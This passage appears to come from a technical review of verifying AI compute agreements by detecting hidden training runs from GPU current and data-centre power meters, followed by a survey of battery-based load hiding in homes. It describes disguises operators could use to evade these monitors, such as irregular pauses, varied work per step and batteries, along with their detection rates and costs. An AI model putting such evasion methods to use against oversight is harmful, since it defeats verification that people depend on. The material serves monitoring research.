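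If the recordings used to fit the forest include training, the program learns to treat it as normal. When ordinary training of the full model made up 7% of the recordings, the check flagged none of a separate full-model training run. It still flagged all of a run that trained only a small set of added parameters. It stopped flagging the training run hidden alongside inference only when training made up about 60% of the recordings. Kimpson used existing training runs for these tests, and an operator who carefully chose which training to include might need less.

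### Protecting the reference

Kimpson's first safeguard is to witness the recording under conditions in which the operator cannot train. This faces the problem Scher and Thiergart raised, that it is hard to know which code is really running. Kimpson compares the problem to verifying nuclear warheads, where inspectors may check each warhead against a template but first need proof that the template is genuine.

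If inspectors screened the recordings with a classifier trained elsewhere, they might reject those of an honest operator. One classifier that Kimpson tried for comparison labelled all the declared prefill as training.

A second safeguard is to record on several days. *ShadowScope* (2025), which introduces a system for checking that GPU programs run as intended, calls existing methods that rely on comparison with reference traces fragile and highly sensitive to interference. In Kimpson's tests, comparison with a small reference taken from about four minutes of one decode run flagged 29% of the decode windows from other days and 11% of those from the rest of the same run.

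The full reference, which drew on several sessions, did much better. Across five decode runs on four days, it flagged only the first window of each run, or 5 of 850 windows. Three of those runs were part of the reference, but the other two had a false-alarm rate of 0.6% per window. It is unknown whether the rate would stay this low for months, through software updates and ageing hardware.

Idling was less consistent. The check flagged 0.1% of the idle windows recorded on one day and 9% of those recorded the next. The recorder may be partly responsible, because it had no filter to remove frequencies too high for its sampling rate, and these could appear as false lower frequencies, called aliases. An idle GPU produces so little real variation that the aliases could have been up to 13 times as strong. Replacing the recorder might therefore change the signature that a verifier measures for an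 idle GPU.

The third safeguard is to run known training from time to time and check that the alarm goes off. This easily exposes the silent failure in the table, where the monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training instead of 100%, but it can miss less severe contamination of the threshold. When training made up 5% of the threshold recordings, the monitor missed the hidden training run that most resembled inference, yet it still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training and so would have passed a simple test.

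The test runs therefore have to resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training would. The signature check loses some of its appeal because a verifier who can build it without examples of disguised training still needs realistic examples to test it. The verifier should also test the monitor on new recordings of declared work, to find permitted jobs that are missing from the reference.

### Both approaches on the same recordings

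The detection rates in the two experiments are not directly comparable, because the models, disguises and recording equipment differed. Kimpson therefore trained several classifiers and tested them on the same recordings used for the signature check.

One detector learned from labelled examples of declared work, training, non-AI work and every disguise except the one in the test. It did nearly as well as the signature check, and detected all the training that ran alongside inference. In its worst result, it detected 76% of windows in a run with irregular step times. It raised three false alarms during the half hour of decode, while the signature check raised none. Such small numbers are weak evidence of a real difference.

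This was a favourable test for the classifier, because it had learned from the GPU it was monitoring. A verifier using the default approach would have to bring a classifier from elsewhere. To see how that might go, Kimpson rebuilt two versions of the classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp had designed, using their published recordings:

| Classifier | Most inference-like hidden run, flagged | Declared prefill, flagged |
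|---|---|---|
| Trained without disguises | 0% | 2.4% |
| Trained with disguises | 100% | 100% |

Neither version would have been usable at this site, because the first missed the hidden run and the second falsely reported training whenever the model processed a prompt. Both classified ordinary training and decode correctly, so a verifier who tested only those would have missed these errors.

The rebuilt classifiers may have been worse than the originals. They were right 91% of the time on the recordings from the first experiment, compared with the published 97%, perhaps partly because Kimpson used a lower sampling rate and fewer figures. Still, the opposite results of the two versions suggest that adding disguises to a classifier's training data can cause new false alarms on permitted work that is poorly represented in that data.

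The signature check also flags unfamiliar work, because it flags anything missing from the reference, but an honest operator can fix this by declaring the work and letting inspectors record it. With a classifier from elsewhere, the verifier may not know which permitted jobs will trigger false alarms until they do.

### What an alarm means

A classifier raises an alarm when it classifies the GPU's activity as training. An alarm from the signature check means only that the GPU is doing something unlike the declared work. While the GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs, Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, and the classifier raised no alarm.

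A higher score does not mean that training is more likely. Windows of hidden training, open training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71. An inspector who saw a score of 0.70 could not tell whether the operator was training a model or multiplying matrices for some other purpose.

Kimpson also recorded a run that performed the training calculations but discarded every update, so the model did not change. The signature check flagged every window. This was correct, because nobody had declared such a run, but an inspector would have been wrong to conclude that the operator had produced a new model. The current depends on the calculations, so the check could not detect whether the program kept the results.

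An agreement could make such alarms useful by requiring operators to declare everything they run. Any undeclared work would then break the rules, whatever its purpose. This would suit a company that serves only a few of its own models. It would be much harder for a cloud company whose customers run new programs every day, because inspectors would have to record each kind of work before it could run without setting off the alarm.

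Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declaration. Investigators would need another way to settle the matter, such as reading the code or rerunning the job.

### From one GPU to many

Both experiments used a single H200. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model that the NLR team fine-tuned has more than 400 times as many parameters as Kimpson's model and would need several GPUs. A company serving many models to changing numbers of users would also have far more declared work to record. Kimpson did not test how quickly the reference, or the effort needed to make it, would grow.

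The disguises were not adapted to the signature check, and they did not include the one Gargiulo and Kulp had the most trouble with. So comparing the signature check's perfect score on 188 episodes with Gargiulo and Kulp's 48 to 88% doesn't show that the signature check is harder to fool. Scher and Thiergart had in mind a government with ample resources, which could test many versions of a disguise on its own chips and probes before using one.

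Rahman has proposed a follow-up with more kinds of sensor. The budget in the Manifund funding proposal, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, includes six consumer GPUs, a Rogowski coil, microphones, a thermal camera, and temperature and magnetic sensors. The coil costs $150 and each GPU costs $900. At that price, the coil would add little to the cost of a data centre, and most of the expense would probably come from recorders, tamper protection and inspectors.

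A verifier could save money by placing one probe on a cable that supplies several GPUs, but neither experiment tested this. The probe would record the sum of the GPUs' currents, so brief events such as optimizer updates would be harder to pick out if only one GPU was training or if the GPUs updated at different times.

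## Detecting training from a meter on the data centre's supply

A meter on a data centre's main supply measures the combined power use of thousands of chips, and a verifier could install it without opening a server. Kimpson and colleagues tested this approach in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, published in October 2026. They expect verifiers will rarely get access to individual GPUs. They think a realistic meter would sit at the input to a rack or a whole facility and take about ten readings a second, a millionth as many as Gargiulo and Kulp's probe.

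At that speed, a meter can't detect the optimizer update on one chip, but it can detect the pause when all the chips stop calculating to exchange results, because their power drops at the same time and the drops add up. The signal therefore depends on the number of chips. When the team trained a model on a single A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU, there were no other chips to wait for, and the card's power varied by only about 0.4% with the rhythm of the steps.

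The team had no recordings from a facility meter, so all the detection rates come from simulated power traces. The simulation combines a published model of training power with a model of inference power that the team made for this study.

### A simulated data centre

*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) examines whether AI data centres could make the power grid oscillate. In its model of training, the chips compute at high power for 55 to 80% of each step, then exchange results at about 30% lower power. A run that draws 100 MW while computing would fall to about 70 MW during each exchange.

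The model gives each run a rate between 0.5 and 1.5 steps a second, a range Ko and Zhu chose because grid monitoring had linked AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz. The length of individual steps varies randomly by about 10%. Fine-tuning follows the same pattern at 0.3 to 0.7 steps a second, with drops of about 80%.

Ko and Zhu left out inference, which they considered intermittent, small in scale and mostly confined to separate low-power equipment. A verifier has to account for it, because inference is the permitted work. Kimpson and colleagues therefore simulated inference as a steady load at half of peak power, with random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz for decode and short bursts at random moments for prefill. They had no measured traces to check the size of the fluctuations against, and deliberately made them large. Around the frequencies typical of training steps, the simulated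 inference's power draw varies more than that of training, but it has no regular rhythm.

Each simulated site uses 90% of its AI power for one main job, either training or inference. The rest goes to four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs. Even a site that follows the rules therefore has some weak training rhythms, and the detector must distinguish these from a main job that is also training.

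### Why the rhythm drifts

In real training runs, the time per step varies. Each step ends only when the slowest GPU finishes, so one faulty part can slow down thousands of chips. Overheating GPUs, overloaded processors and congested network links can cut a run's speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over a day shift the speed by another 1 to 2%.

Ko and Zhu's model lacks such lasting changes, because the random variation in one step does not affect the next. Kimpson and colleagues added a drift in which each step keeps 98% of the previous step's deviation from the normal rate and adds a small random change. A slowdown fades to about a third of its size after 50 steps, or roughly a minute.

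Drift in the training step rate makes the rhythm hard to find with an ordinary power spectrum. A spectrum of five minutes of data can separate frequencies about 0.003 Hz apart, but this precision helps only if the step rate stays constant. If it wanders over a range of 0.1 Hz, its peak spreads across about 30 of these intervals and may disappear into the noise.

### Following a moving rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues borrowed their method from sonar operators and astronomers, who face a similar problem. Sonar operators use it to follow a faint tone whose pitch slowly changes, and astronomers use it to search for gravitational waves from spinning neutron stars.

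The program first subtracts the average power from a five-minute trace. It then cuts the trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, each starting 8 seconds after the one before, and calculates a power spectrum for each frame. Because each frame lasts 16 seconds, the frequencies in its spectrum are 1/16 Hz apart, and 23 of them fall in the search band from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz.

Next, the program compares each frequency with the others in the same frame:

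contrast = ln(strength at this frequency / median strength in the frame)

A contrast of 0 is typical, and 2.4 means about 11 times the median. Dividing by the median prevents a general rise in activity from looking like a rhythm.

The last step is to find the best path through the 36 frames. A path picks one frequency per frame, collects the contrast there, and pays a penalty of 1 for every 0.0625 Hz it moves between frames. The score of a trace is

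V = the highest value, over all paths, of (sum of contrasts − sum of penalties) / number of frames

Suppose there are only three frames and three frequencies, with these contrasts:

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8750 Hz | **2.4** | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9375 Hz | 0.5 | **2.6** | **0.9** |
| 1.0000 Hz | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The best path starts at 0.8750 Hz with a total of 2.4. In the second frame, moving up to 0.9375 Hz subtracts 1 but adds 2.6, bringing the total to 4.0, while staying would give 2.7. In the third frame, the contrast is highest at 1.0000 Hz, but the path stays at 0.9375 Hz because that gives a total of 4.9, while moving would give 4.0 − 1 + 1.5 = 4.5. V is therefore 4.9 / 3, or about 1.63. The best path that never moves would score 1.33.

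With 23 frequencies and 36 frames there are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, far too many to check individually. But the program only needs to store the best path to each frequency in the current frame, because if two paths reach the same frequency and continue in the same way, the worse one will stay worse. This method is the Viterbi algorithm, a form of dynamic programming, and it needs fewer than 20,000 comparisons for a five-minute trace.

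The program finds a best path in any trace, including one that contains only noise, so it also needs a threshold. The team simulated permitted sites and set the threshold at about 0.91, the score that only 1% of the simulated traces exceeded. In one example with inference, the best path only linked random fluctuations and scored 0.73.

### Detection rates and the minimum meter

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every training run when the step rate drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. Drifts of 0.8 and 1.5 Hz are extreme, since the runs average only about one step a second. A test that looks for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs without drift, but only 59% at a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. A second fixed-frequency test never detected more than 3% of runs. It works only if the rhythm stays in phase for the whole trace, and random variation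 in step length prevents that even without drift.

Each rate comes from 200 simulated training traces and 200 permitted ones. At a 1% false-alarm rate, only two of the permitted traces can exceed the threshold, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be 2% or 3%.

The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. A longer window causes trouble because averaging over τ seconds shrinks a wave of frequency f to |sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)| of its original size. With f = 1 Hz and τ = 1 second, the numerator is sin(π), which is zero. Each reading then covers exactly one full cycle, so every reading is the same. Other step rates do better:

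| Step rate | Swing left by a 0.5-second window | Swing left by a 1-second window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Hz | 90% | 64% |
| 1.0 Hz | 64% | 0% |
| 1.5 Hz | 30% | 21% |

With fast sampling, the tracker detected 94% of runs when the meter averaged over half a second, and 32% when it averaged over a full second. The tracker detected 33% when the meter took only one reading a second.

Two readings a second are enough only because the tracker can use aliases, the false rhythms that appear when a meter samples too slowly. A 1.3 Hz rhythm, for example, appears at 0.7 Hz, which is still inside the search band. Many meters filter out aliases, and one with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band.

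Aliases could also cause false alarms. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes an oscillation at about 14.7 Hz that the utility Dominion Energy recorded for about two hours in an area with many data centres. The owner of one facility confirmed that its uninterruptible power supplies had caused the oscillation. A meter with no filter that took two instantaneous readings a second would show it at about 0.7 Hz, where it could be mistaken for training.

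Many utilities already own faster instruments. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) takes time-stamped readings of voltage and current on the grid, typically 30 or 60 times a second. PNNL's *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026), a report from a US government laboratory, finds PMUs highly effective for slow oscillations but less accurate for fast ones. Training steps cause oscillations that are slow by this standard, so a verifier might be able to use these PMUs, but would need the utility's cooperation and a way to check that nobody had altered the data.

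The rhythm must also pass through the equipment between the chips and the meter. In the simulation, equipment that removed half of the swing near the step rate barely affected detection, but removing 90% or more near the middle of the band roughly halved detection. Ordinary power supplies shouldn't weaken the swing this much, because they spread a sudden change over only about 50 milliseconds, according to Cheerla. A battery built to cancel the swing could remove it completely, but the simulation did not include one.

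### Eight disguises

Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight ways to disguise the schedule of a training run. They assumed the operator knew the detector, its threshold and the type of meter. Seven of the eight often evaded the fixed-frequency tests, and the most effective evaded them in 88% of five-minute windows. The tracker was much harder to evade, and detected at least 95% of windows in 43 of the 46 settings.

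| Kind of disguise | Most windows hidden from the tracker | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adding irregular pauses | 24% | 159% more time |
| Making the step rate drift | 3% | Up to several times as long |
| Varying the work per step, first form | 55% | 267% more computing |
| Varying the work per step, strongest form | 73% | 93% more computing |
| Five others, which move or reshape the rhythm or mix training with other work | 0% | Mostly not measured |

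Pauses waste time because the chips sit idle. Varying the work per step keeps them busy, so the run processes examples as fast as before, but only extreme variation does much to hide the training. Varying the work also makes the model learn less from each example, because a step that processes many more examples than usual improves the model by more than a normal step, but not in proportion. The run therefore needs more examples to reach the same quality.

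To measure how much extra computing the disguise requires, the team trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens, with and without it. The strongest form of the disguise needed 93% more computing to reach the same result, or 81% more after the team tuned the training settings. At that rate, a job that normally takes a month would take nearly two. This overhead is within the range that Gargiulo and Kulp measured for disguises against their probe.

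The overhead for a frontier model could be quite different. A standard theory of batch size predicted an overhead of 53 to 184% for the first form, depending on how much a run benefits from larger batches. For the small test model it predicted 163%, well below the measured 267%. Nobody has checked these figures on a large model.

The perfect result against mixing is weak evidence that the method would detect a small training run at a site that mostly does inference. As the main run's share of the power fell, the simulation gave the rest to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which have their own rhythms in power use. In a separate test, a set of classifiers detected a run that shared the metered power equally with unrelated work.

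### A day of evidence

An operator who hides training in most five-minute windows may still be caught, because a large training run lasts for days or months. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 day-long runs for each form of work variation and combined the 288 windows in each day into one decision.

They compare the score of each window with those of 5,000 simulated windows of permitted work. If p is the share of permitted windows that scored at least as high, the window counts as a factor of

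1 / (2√p)

The verifier multiplies these factors together as they arrive, and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A window that scores higher than half of the permitted ones multiplies the product by 0.71, one that scores higher than 99% of them multiplies it by 5, and one that scores higher than all 5,000 multiplies it by about 35. Starting from a product of 1, two windows in a row that score higher than all 5,000 would set off the alarm, and so would sixteen in a row that score higher than 90%.

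During permitted work, the procedure resembles a series of fair bets on training, because the factors average 1 and the verifier can't expect to gain. A gambler making fair bets has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever turning one dollar into a thousand, however long the game lasts. The same limit applies to false alarms, so the verifier can keep watching and stop at any time. In the simulation, 3 of 2,000 permitted sites set off an alarm within a day.

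The test caught every run that used the first form of work variation within six hours. Against the strongest form it was slower:

| Time watched | First form caught | Strongest form caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

For 25 of the runs that escaped detection, the product did not tend to grow, so this test would not have caught them however long it ran. Whether a run escaped depended strongly on its step rate, which the simulation chose at random. An operator who knew how the detector worked could choose a rate that gave a better than 13% chance of escape.

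A better detector might help somewhat. Adding up the evidence from all possible paths, instead of using only the best one, raised detection of the strongest form from 28% to 36% of windows.

### Innocent causes of the same rhythm

Inference sometimes has a regular power rhythm, but the false-alarm rates are based on the assumption that permitted inference has none. In the recordings by Wang and colleagues, a server handling a constant number of equally long requests repeated the same power pattern every few seconds. Kimpson and colleagues expect similar cycles when a company processes a large batch of documents offline or uses a group of servers only for prefill.

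Watching for longer makes this problem worse, because a regular batch job could score highly in every window and set off the alarm within minutes. When a high score occurs only by chance, ordinary scores soon bring the product back down. With such a batch job, the limit of one false alarm in a thousand would no longer apply, because it depends on permitted windows resembling the simulated ones and varying independently.

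The team also measured a fluctuation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz on a single A100. It came from the card's power controller and appeared whenever the load varied. It should matter less at a large site, since the controllers on different cards are not synchronised and their fluctuations would partly cancel.

The team tested whether a more elaborate detector could recognise such look-alikes by combining the tracker's score with seven other features of a trace. Three classifiers based on these features separated simulated training from simulated inference perfectly. But they also labelled at least 97% of the traces from five other kinds of load as training. These included a power controller's cycle, inference requests that arrived in regular waves, and a non-AI program with a similar cycle. Some of the look-alikes were the simulated training run with small changes, so it isn't surprising that the classifiers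 mistook them for training.

Astronomers who search for gravitational waves list the frequencies that their instruments are known to produce and discard any signal that matches one. A verifier could make a similar list for each data centre, but would need access to the site. An operator who learned the list could also move its training rhythm to one of the ignored frequencies.

The tracker would also respond to any smaller training runs that an agreement allowed. It can detect a rhythm, but not whether the run producing it exceeds the permitted size.

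### Rhythms measured at real facilities

The closest thing to a field test comes from Dominion Energy, which serves the large cluster of data centres in Virginia. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) investigates power swings at a substation that supplies a data centre. Staff had noticed the swings after a nearby line failed, so at first they looked like a sign of grid instability. Longer records showed that the load itself was rising and falling. Cheerla reports that the swings repeated at about 0.40 Hz in roughly a year of phasor measurement unit (PMU) data.

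This shows that a rhythm in the tracker's search band can pass through a data centre's electrical equipment and reach a sensor on the grid, but not that training caused this one. This rhythm is slower than that of any main training run in Ko and Zhu's model, though it would fit one of their fine-tuning jobs. It also falls within the range of the A100's power controller, although the effects of the controllers on thousands of cards should mostly cancel out.

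Real training rhythms may be slower and stronger than the simulated ones. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) cites swings of tens of megawatts at 0.05 to 1 Hz. One of its traces alternates between about 50% and 100% of rated power once a second, a deeper drop than the 30% in the simulation. In written answers after a webinar, NASPI (2026), a North American group that promotes PMUs, gives a typical range of 0.1 to 1 Hz for training steps.

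Deeper swings would make training easier to detect, but the tracker as built could miss runs with slow steps. A 20-second step doesn't fit into a 16-second frame, so such a run could escape detection without any disguise. The verifier could fix this by using longer frames and searching lower frequencies, but the tracker would then follow changes in the rhythm less closely. PMUs would still be suitable, since utilities already use them for oscillations from about 0.1 to 2 Hz, according to NASPI.

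Ko and Zhu compared their simulated traces with public traces from Google and with GPU measurements. The simulated traces looked similar to the real ones, but the main frequencies differed. Researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta told Ko and Zhu that the patterns matched their experience. Neither check tests the model numerically. A webinar audience member said that very few public recordings come from actual facilities rather than test rigs. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents on how data centres behave electrically and found that nearly all simulations of such oscillations use synthetic power traces or traces derived from the computers' own readings.

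The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, now wants recorders at large data centres so that engineers can find out why the centres' load sometimes drops suddenly. More measurements may therefore soon be available. But Albustami, Taha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Center Load Reductions* that such recorders usually measure only electrical quantities at the grid connection. These may not show whether a sudden drop occurred because the computers stopped working or because the site switched to backup power.

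To test the tracker properly, researchers would need recordings like these and a reliable log of what the computers were doing, including long periods of inference for real users. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record training on many GPUs with an external meter, but do not yet have the equipment.

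## Hiding household activity with batteries and dummy loads

The disguises tested on AI training changed what the computers did, and many slowed the training. A battery between the meter and the machines could change the power trace without affecting the computation. Engineers have studied this idea mainly in homes, where they call it load hiding. Hart mentioned it in 1989, and more detailed designs followed from about 2010, as utilities installed smart meters that report a home's electricity use every few minutes or even every second.

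Householders usually can't alter the meter and have to pay for whatever it records, so they can hide their activity only by changing the current they draw from the grid, either by storing energy or by using more of it.

### How a battery flattens the load

Suppose a home has a battery that holds 2 kWh and a controller that tries to keep the meter at 1.2 kW. When the home uses less than that, the battery charges with the difference. When the home uses more, the battery supplies the excess. The battery starts this evening half full:

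| Hour starting | Home uses | Battery | Meter shows | Stored at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17:00 | 0.7 kW | Charges at 0.5 kW | 1.2 kW | 1.5 kWh |
| 18:00 | 2.7 kW | Supplies 1.5 kW | 1.2 kW | 0 |
| 19:00 | 2.0 kW | Empty | 2.0 kW | 0 |
| 20:00 | 0.2 kW | Charges at 1.0 kW | 1.2 kW | 1.0 kWh |
| 21:00 | 0.2 kW | Charges at 1.0 kW | 1.2 kW | 2.0 kWh |
| 22:00 | 0.2 kW | Full | 0.2 kW | 2.0 kWh |

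For the first two hours, the meter readings don't show that somebody has started cooking. By 19:00 the battery is empty, so the meter shows the home's real use. By 22:00 the battery is full and can't absorb any more, so the meter shows the real use again.

The target was a little too high, because the home used only 1.0 kW on average. With a target of 1.0 kW, a 2.7 kWh battery that started with 2.4 kWh stored would have kept the meter reading flat all evening. But to choose those numbers, the controller would have needed to know the evening's electricity use in advance.

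### Steady targets and their weak points

In 2010 Kalogridis and colleagues proposed a design known as best effort, which uses the battery to keep the metered load constant for as long as possible. Negishi, Haruta and colleagues (2016) explain in *Monetary Fair Battery-based Load Hiding Scheme for Multiple Households* that the controller discharges the battery at the maximum rate when it reaches its upper limit and charges it at the maximum rate when it reaches its lower limit.

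McLaughlin, McDaniel and Aiello (2011), in *Protecting Consumer Privacy from Electric Load Monitoring*, objected that nobody had tested this idea with a realistic battery. Their design, Non-Intrusive Load Leveling (NILL), is meant to keep the load steady even while the battery recovers. When the battery runs low, the controller switches to a second target equal to the battery's fastest safe charging rate, which still hides any load smaller than that rate. When the battery is full, the target drops to just below the home's current use, so the battery slowly drains. After each recovery, the controller moves the normal target closer to the home's recent average.

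The team simulated a 6 kWh lead-acid battery, which would have cost about $1,000 and lasted a year or two. They used demand readings taken once a second in four homes in the north-eastern United States, over 29 to 61 days. The number of matching on and off steps, which Hart's method relies on, fell by 94 to 97%.

McLaughlin and colleagues report that only 1.1 to 5.9 useful pairs of steps a day still matched real appliance events, not counting changes below 60 W, which they thought a battery could easily imitate. With the small changes included, about 90 to 260 genuine pairs a day remained. The team counted steps instead of running a program that names appliances, so the test doesn't directly show how far appliance recognition would have fallen. The battery was also too small to hide the broad daily pattern.

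A year later, *Minimizing Private Data Disclosures in the Smart Grid*, by Weining Yang of Purdue University and colleagues including McLaughlin and McDaniel, described attacks on both designs. The attacks recover the exact size of changes in the home's load by exploiting times when the battery is nearly full or empty. If the battery is charging at a constant 2 kW, for example, it adds the same amount to each meter reading, so a jump from 2.3 to 4.3 kW means that something in the home has just started drawing 2 kW.

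McLaughlin and colleagues had expected that attackers who knew the design could learn more than ordinary appliance-recognition programs could. For instance, a sudden burst of visible steps in the metered load suggests that the battery has run low. An observer could then track changes in the target load to estimate how full the battery was.

### Moving the load in steps

Yang's team proposed letting the metered load change, but only between fixed levels. If the levels are 1 kW apart and the home uses 1.3 kW, the controller can charge the battery at 0.7 kW to make the meter show 2 kW, or discharge it at 0.3 kW to make the meter show 1 kW. If the home's use then rises to 1.8 kW, the reading can stay the same. Many different loads produce the same reading, so nobody can recover the exact size of a change.

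Choosing whether to round up or down also helps the controller keep the battery away from its limits. One version, called lazy stepping, stays at the same level for as long as possible. Another charges the battery until it is full, then discharges it until it is empty, and a third chooses at random.

The stepping designs beat best effort and NILL on measures of how much information the meter reveals. Lazy stepping usually did best, according to the survey *Privacy-Aware Smart Metering* (2018), and *Load Hiding of Household's Power Demand* (2014) also chose a version of it as the most promising battery method. It can work with a battery of only 0.5 kWh, a twelfth the size of the one McLaughlin and colleagues simulated. But the survey warns that general conclusions are hard to draw from rules of thumb like these, and that an attacker can often reverse-engineer a controller that always reacts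 the same way.

### Hiding whether anyone is home

A burglar may care less about which appliances are running than about whether the house is empty. In *Combined Heat and Privacy*, Chen, Irwin and colleagues (2014) tested a simple program that infers somebody is home when the average, variation or range of power use rises above its usual night-time value.

They scored the program with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. On one day of readings from a real home, the program scored 0.78. Hiding the load with NILL and a 6 kWh battery reduced the score only to 0.74, and lazy stepping with a 0.5 kWh battery reduced it to 0.42. People use the most electricity when they are at home and awake, which is also when a battery is most likely to run out. Lazy stepping obscures the details of the load, but the readings still show higher use during those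 hours.

Chen and colleagues proposed using an electric water heater instead. A typical heater runs at 4.5 kW for about three hours a day, using 13.5 kWh, more than twice the capacity of the 6 kWh battery. The hot water stores the energy until somebody needs it, so the heater can run at almost any time.

Their controller uses this freedom to heat the water slowly when the rest of the home is using little power, which fills in the low parts of the trace. Keeping the total at or above about 1 kW took less than 5% of the home's energy. When everyone is out, the controller also varies the heater's power to replay patterns recorded earlier from the home's own appliances. It picks patterns from a similar time of day, so that a coffee maker doesn't seem to switch on at midnight, and changes each one slightly to make repeats harder to spot.

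In a simulation of one summer week, the heater reduced the detection score from 0.44 to 0.045, and the home never ran out of hot water. The battery test covered a different period, so its score without protection was higher and the final scores are not directly comparable. The simulation covered only one home and one simple attack. The heater sometimes failed to hide an empty house because all its water was already hot, and a long holiday would make this more likely.

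The team built a prototype in a real house, with 18 dimmer switches controlling lamps in place of a heater. The prototype tracked the residents' phones by GPS to determine when to imitate them. A household that installed such a system would therefore keep a precise record of the activity it wanted to hide.

The main advantage of using a water heater instead of a battery is cost. Chen and colleagues estimated that 6 kWh of usable battery capacity cost $708 a year, about half of an average American home's electricity bill, and that at least 20% of the stored energy would be lost. The water heater uses no extra energy because it just heats the water at different times, but only 38% of American homes had an electric one.

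At those prices, even a dummy load, a device that uses power only to change the meter reading, was a serious alternative to batteries. At 12 cents per kWh, $708 would supply one with about 16 kWh a day for a year.

### Measuring the leak in bits

A low score for one detection program doesn't rule out a better program. Yang's team therefore measured privacy with mutual information, which describes how much the meter readings reduce an observer's uncertainty about the home's real use:

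I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here X is the home's power use and Y is the meter reading. H(X) is the observer's uncertainty about X before seeing the meter, in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For example, a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit if the meter reveals the result and zero if it reveals nothing about it.

*Information-Theoretic Privacy for Smart Metering Systems with a Rechargeable Battery* (Li, Khisti and Mahajan, 2015) derives the smallest leakage that any controller can achieve with a battery of a given size. In its simplest example, the home uses either 0 or 1 unit of energy at each step, with equal probability. The battery holds 0 or 1 unit and loses no energy, and the meter can show only 0 or 1. Without the battery, the meter leaks one bit per step.

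If a home draws a unit from the grid whenever its battery is empty and nothing whenever it is full, the meter shows the home's use exactly, one step late. Each reading doesn't depend on what the home is using at that moment, but it does depend on what the home used in the step before. Using a unit leaves the battery empty, so the next reading is 1, and using nothing leaves it full, so the next reading is 0.

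The best controller tosses a coin whenever it has a choice:

| Stored | Home uses | Meter shows | Stored afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 1, at random | 0 or 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 or 1, at random | 0 or 1 |

This reduces the leakage to half a bit per step, and Li and colleagues proved that no controller can do better with this battery. Their general formula applies when the home's use at each step is independent of the steps before:

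minimum leakage = smallest possible value of H(S − X) − H(S)

S is the amount of energy in the battery, and the minimum is over all possible probability distributions of S. In the example, the minimum occurs when the battery is equally likely to be empty or full, so H(S) is 1 bit. S − X is then −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, which gives an uncertainty of 1.5 bits, 0.5 bits more than H(S).

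The best controller produces meter readings with the same statistics as the home's real use, rather than a flat line. The readings look like those of an ordinary home with no battery, but they correspond to a somewhat different sequence of events.

The assumption of independence doesn't hold in real homes, since a heater that is on now will probably still be on in a second. Li and colleagues also give a method for power use that depends on the previous step, but it requires a numerical search and has no simple formula. A householder also can't tell from an average in bits which facts leaked.

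### Why some leakage remains

A larger battery reduces the information that the meter leaks. For a home with six identical devices, each on half the time, the meter would leak about 2.3 bits per step without a battery. The minimum leakage is 0.46 bits per step with a battery that can run one device for five steps, and 0.38 bits with one that can run it for six.

Li and colleagues also studied a home whose use varies evenly between 0 and 1 unit per step. With a battery that holds B units, where B is at least 2, a fairly simple controller leaks about 0.72/B bits per step, so doubling the battery halves the leakage. No controller can leak less than

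½ log₂(1 + 1/B²)

bits per step. For a battery of 10 units, the true minimum therefore lies between about 0.007 and 0.072 bits. It is never zero for a finite battery.

A battery can only store energy and release it later, so over any period the total on the meter can differ from the home's real use by no more than the battery's capacity. If a family with a 6 kWh battery uses 30 kWh on a day at home and 8 kWh on a day away, the meter will show at least 24 kWh on the first day and at most 14 kWh on the second, and no controller can make those days look the same without wasting energy.

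Keeping the metered load perfectly flat requires a battery large enough to cover the largest cumulative gap between the home's use and a constant supply. If use varies at random, that gap tends to grow over time, so any finite battery will eventually fill up or run out. The alternative is to keep the metered load at the home's highest possible level and waste whatever the home doesn't need. This leaks nothing and requires no battery, but the bill could be several times higher.

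### Controllers that learn

Recent designs use machine learning to control when a battery charges. Zhang and Mustafa (2026), in *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy*, trained a controller that imitates appliances, much as the water heater did. It uses ten recordings of real appliances. It charges the battery in the pattern of one recording to add a false appliance to the trace, and discharges it in the same pattern to subtract one.

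The controller learned by trial and error against a program that tries to reconstruct the home's normal load from the altered trace. It received a larger reward when the reconstruction was worse. That program doesn't recognise appliances, so the controller was never trained against the appliance-recognition programs used in the test.

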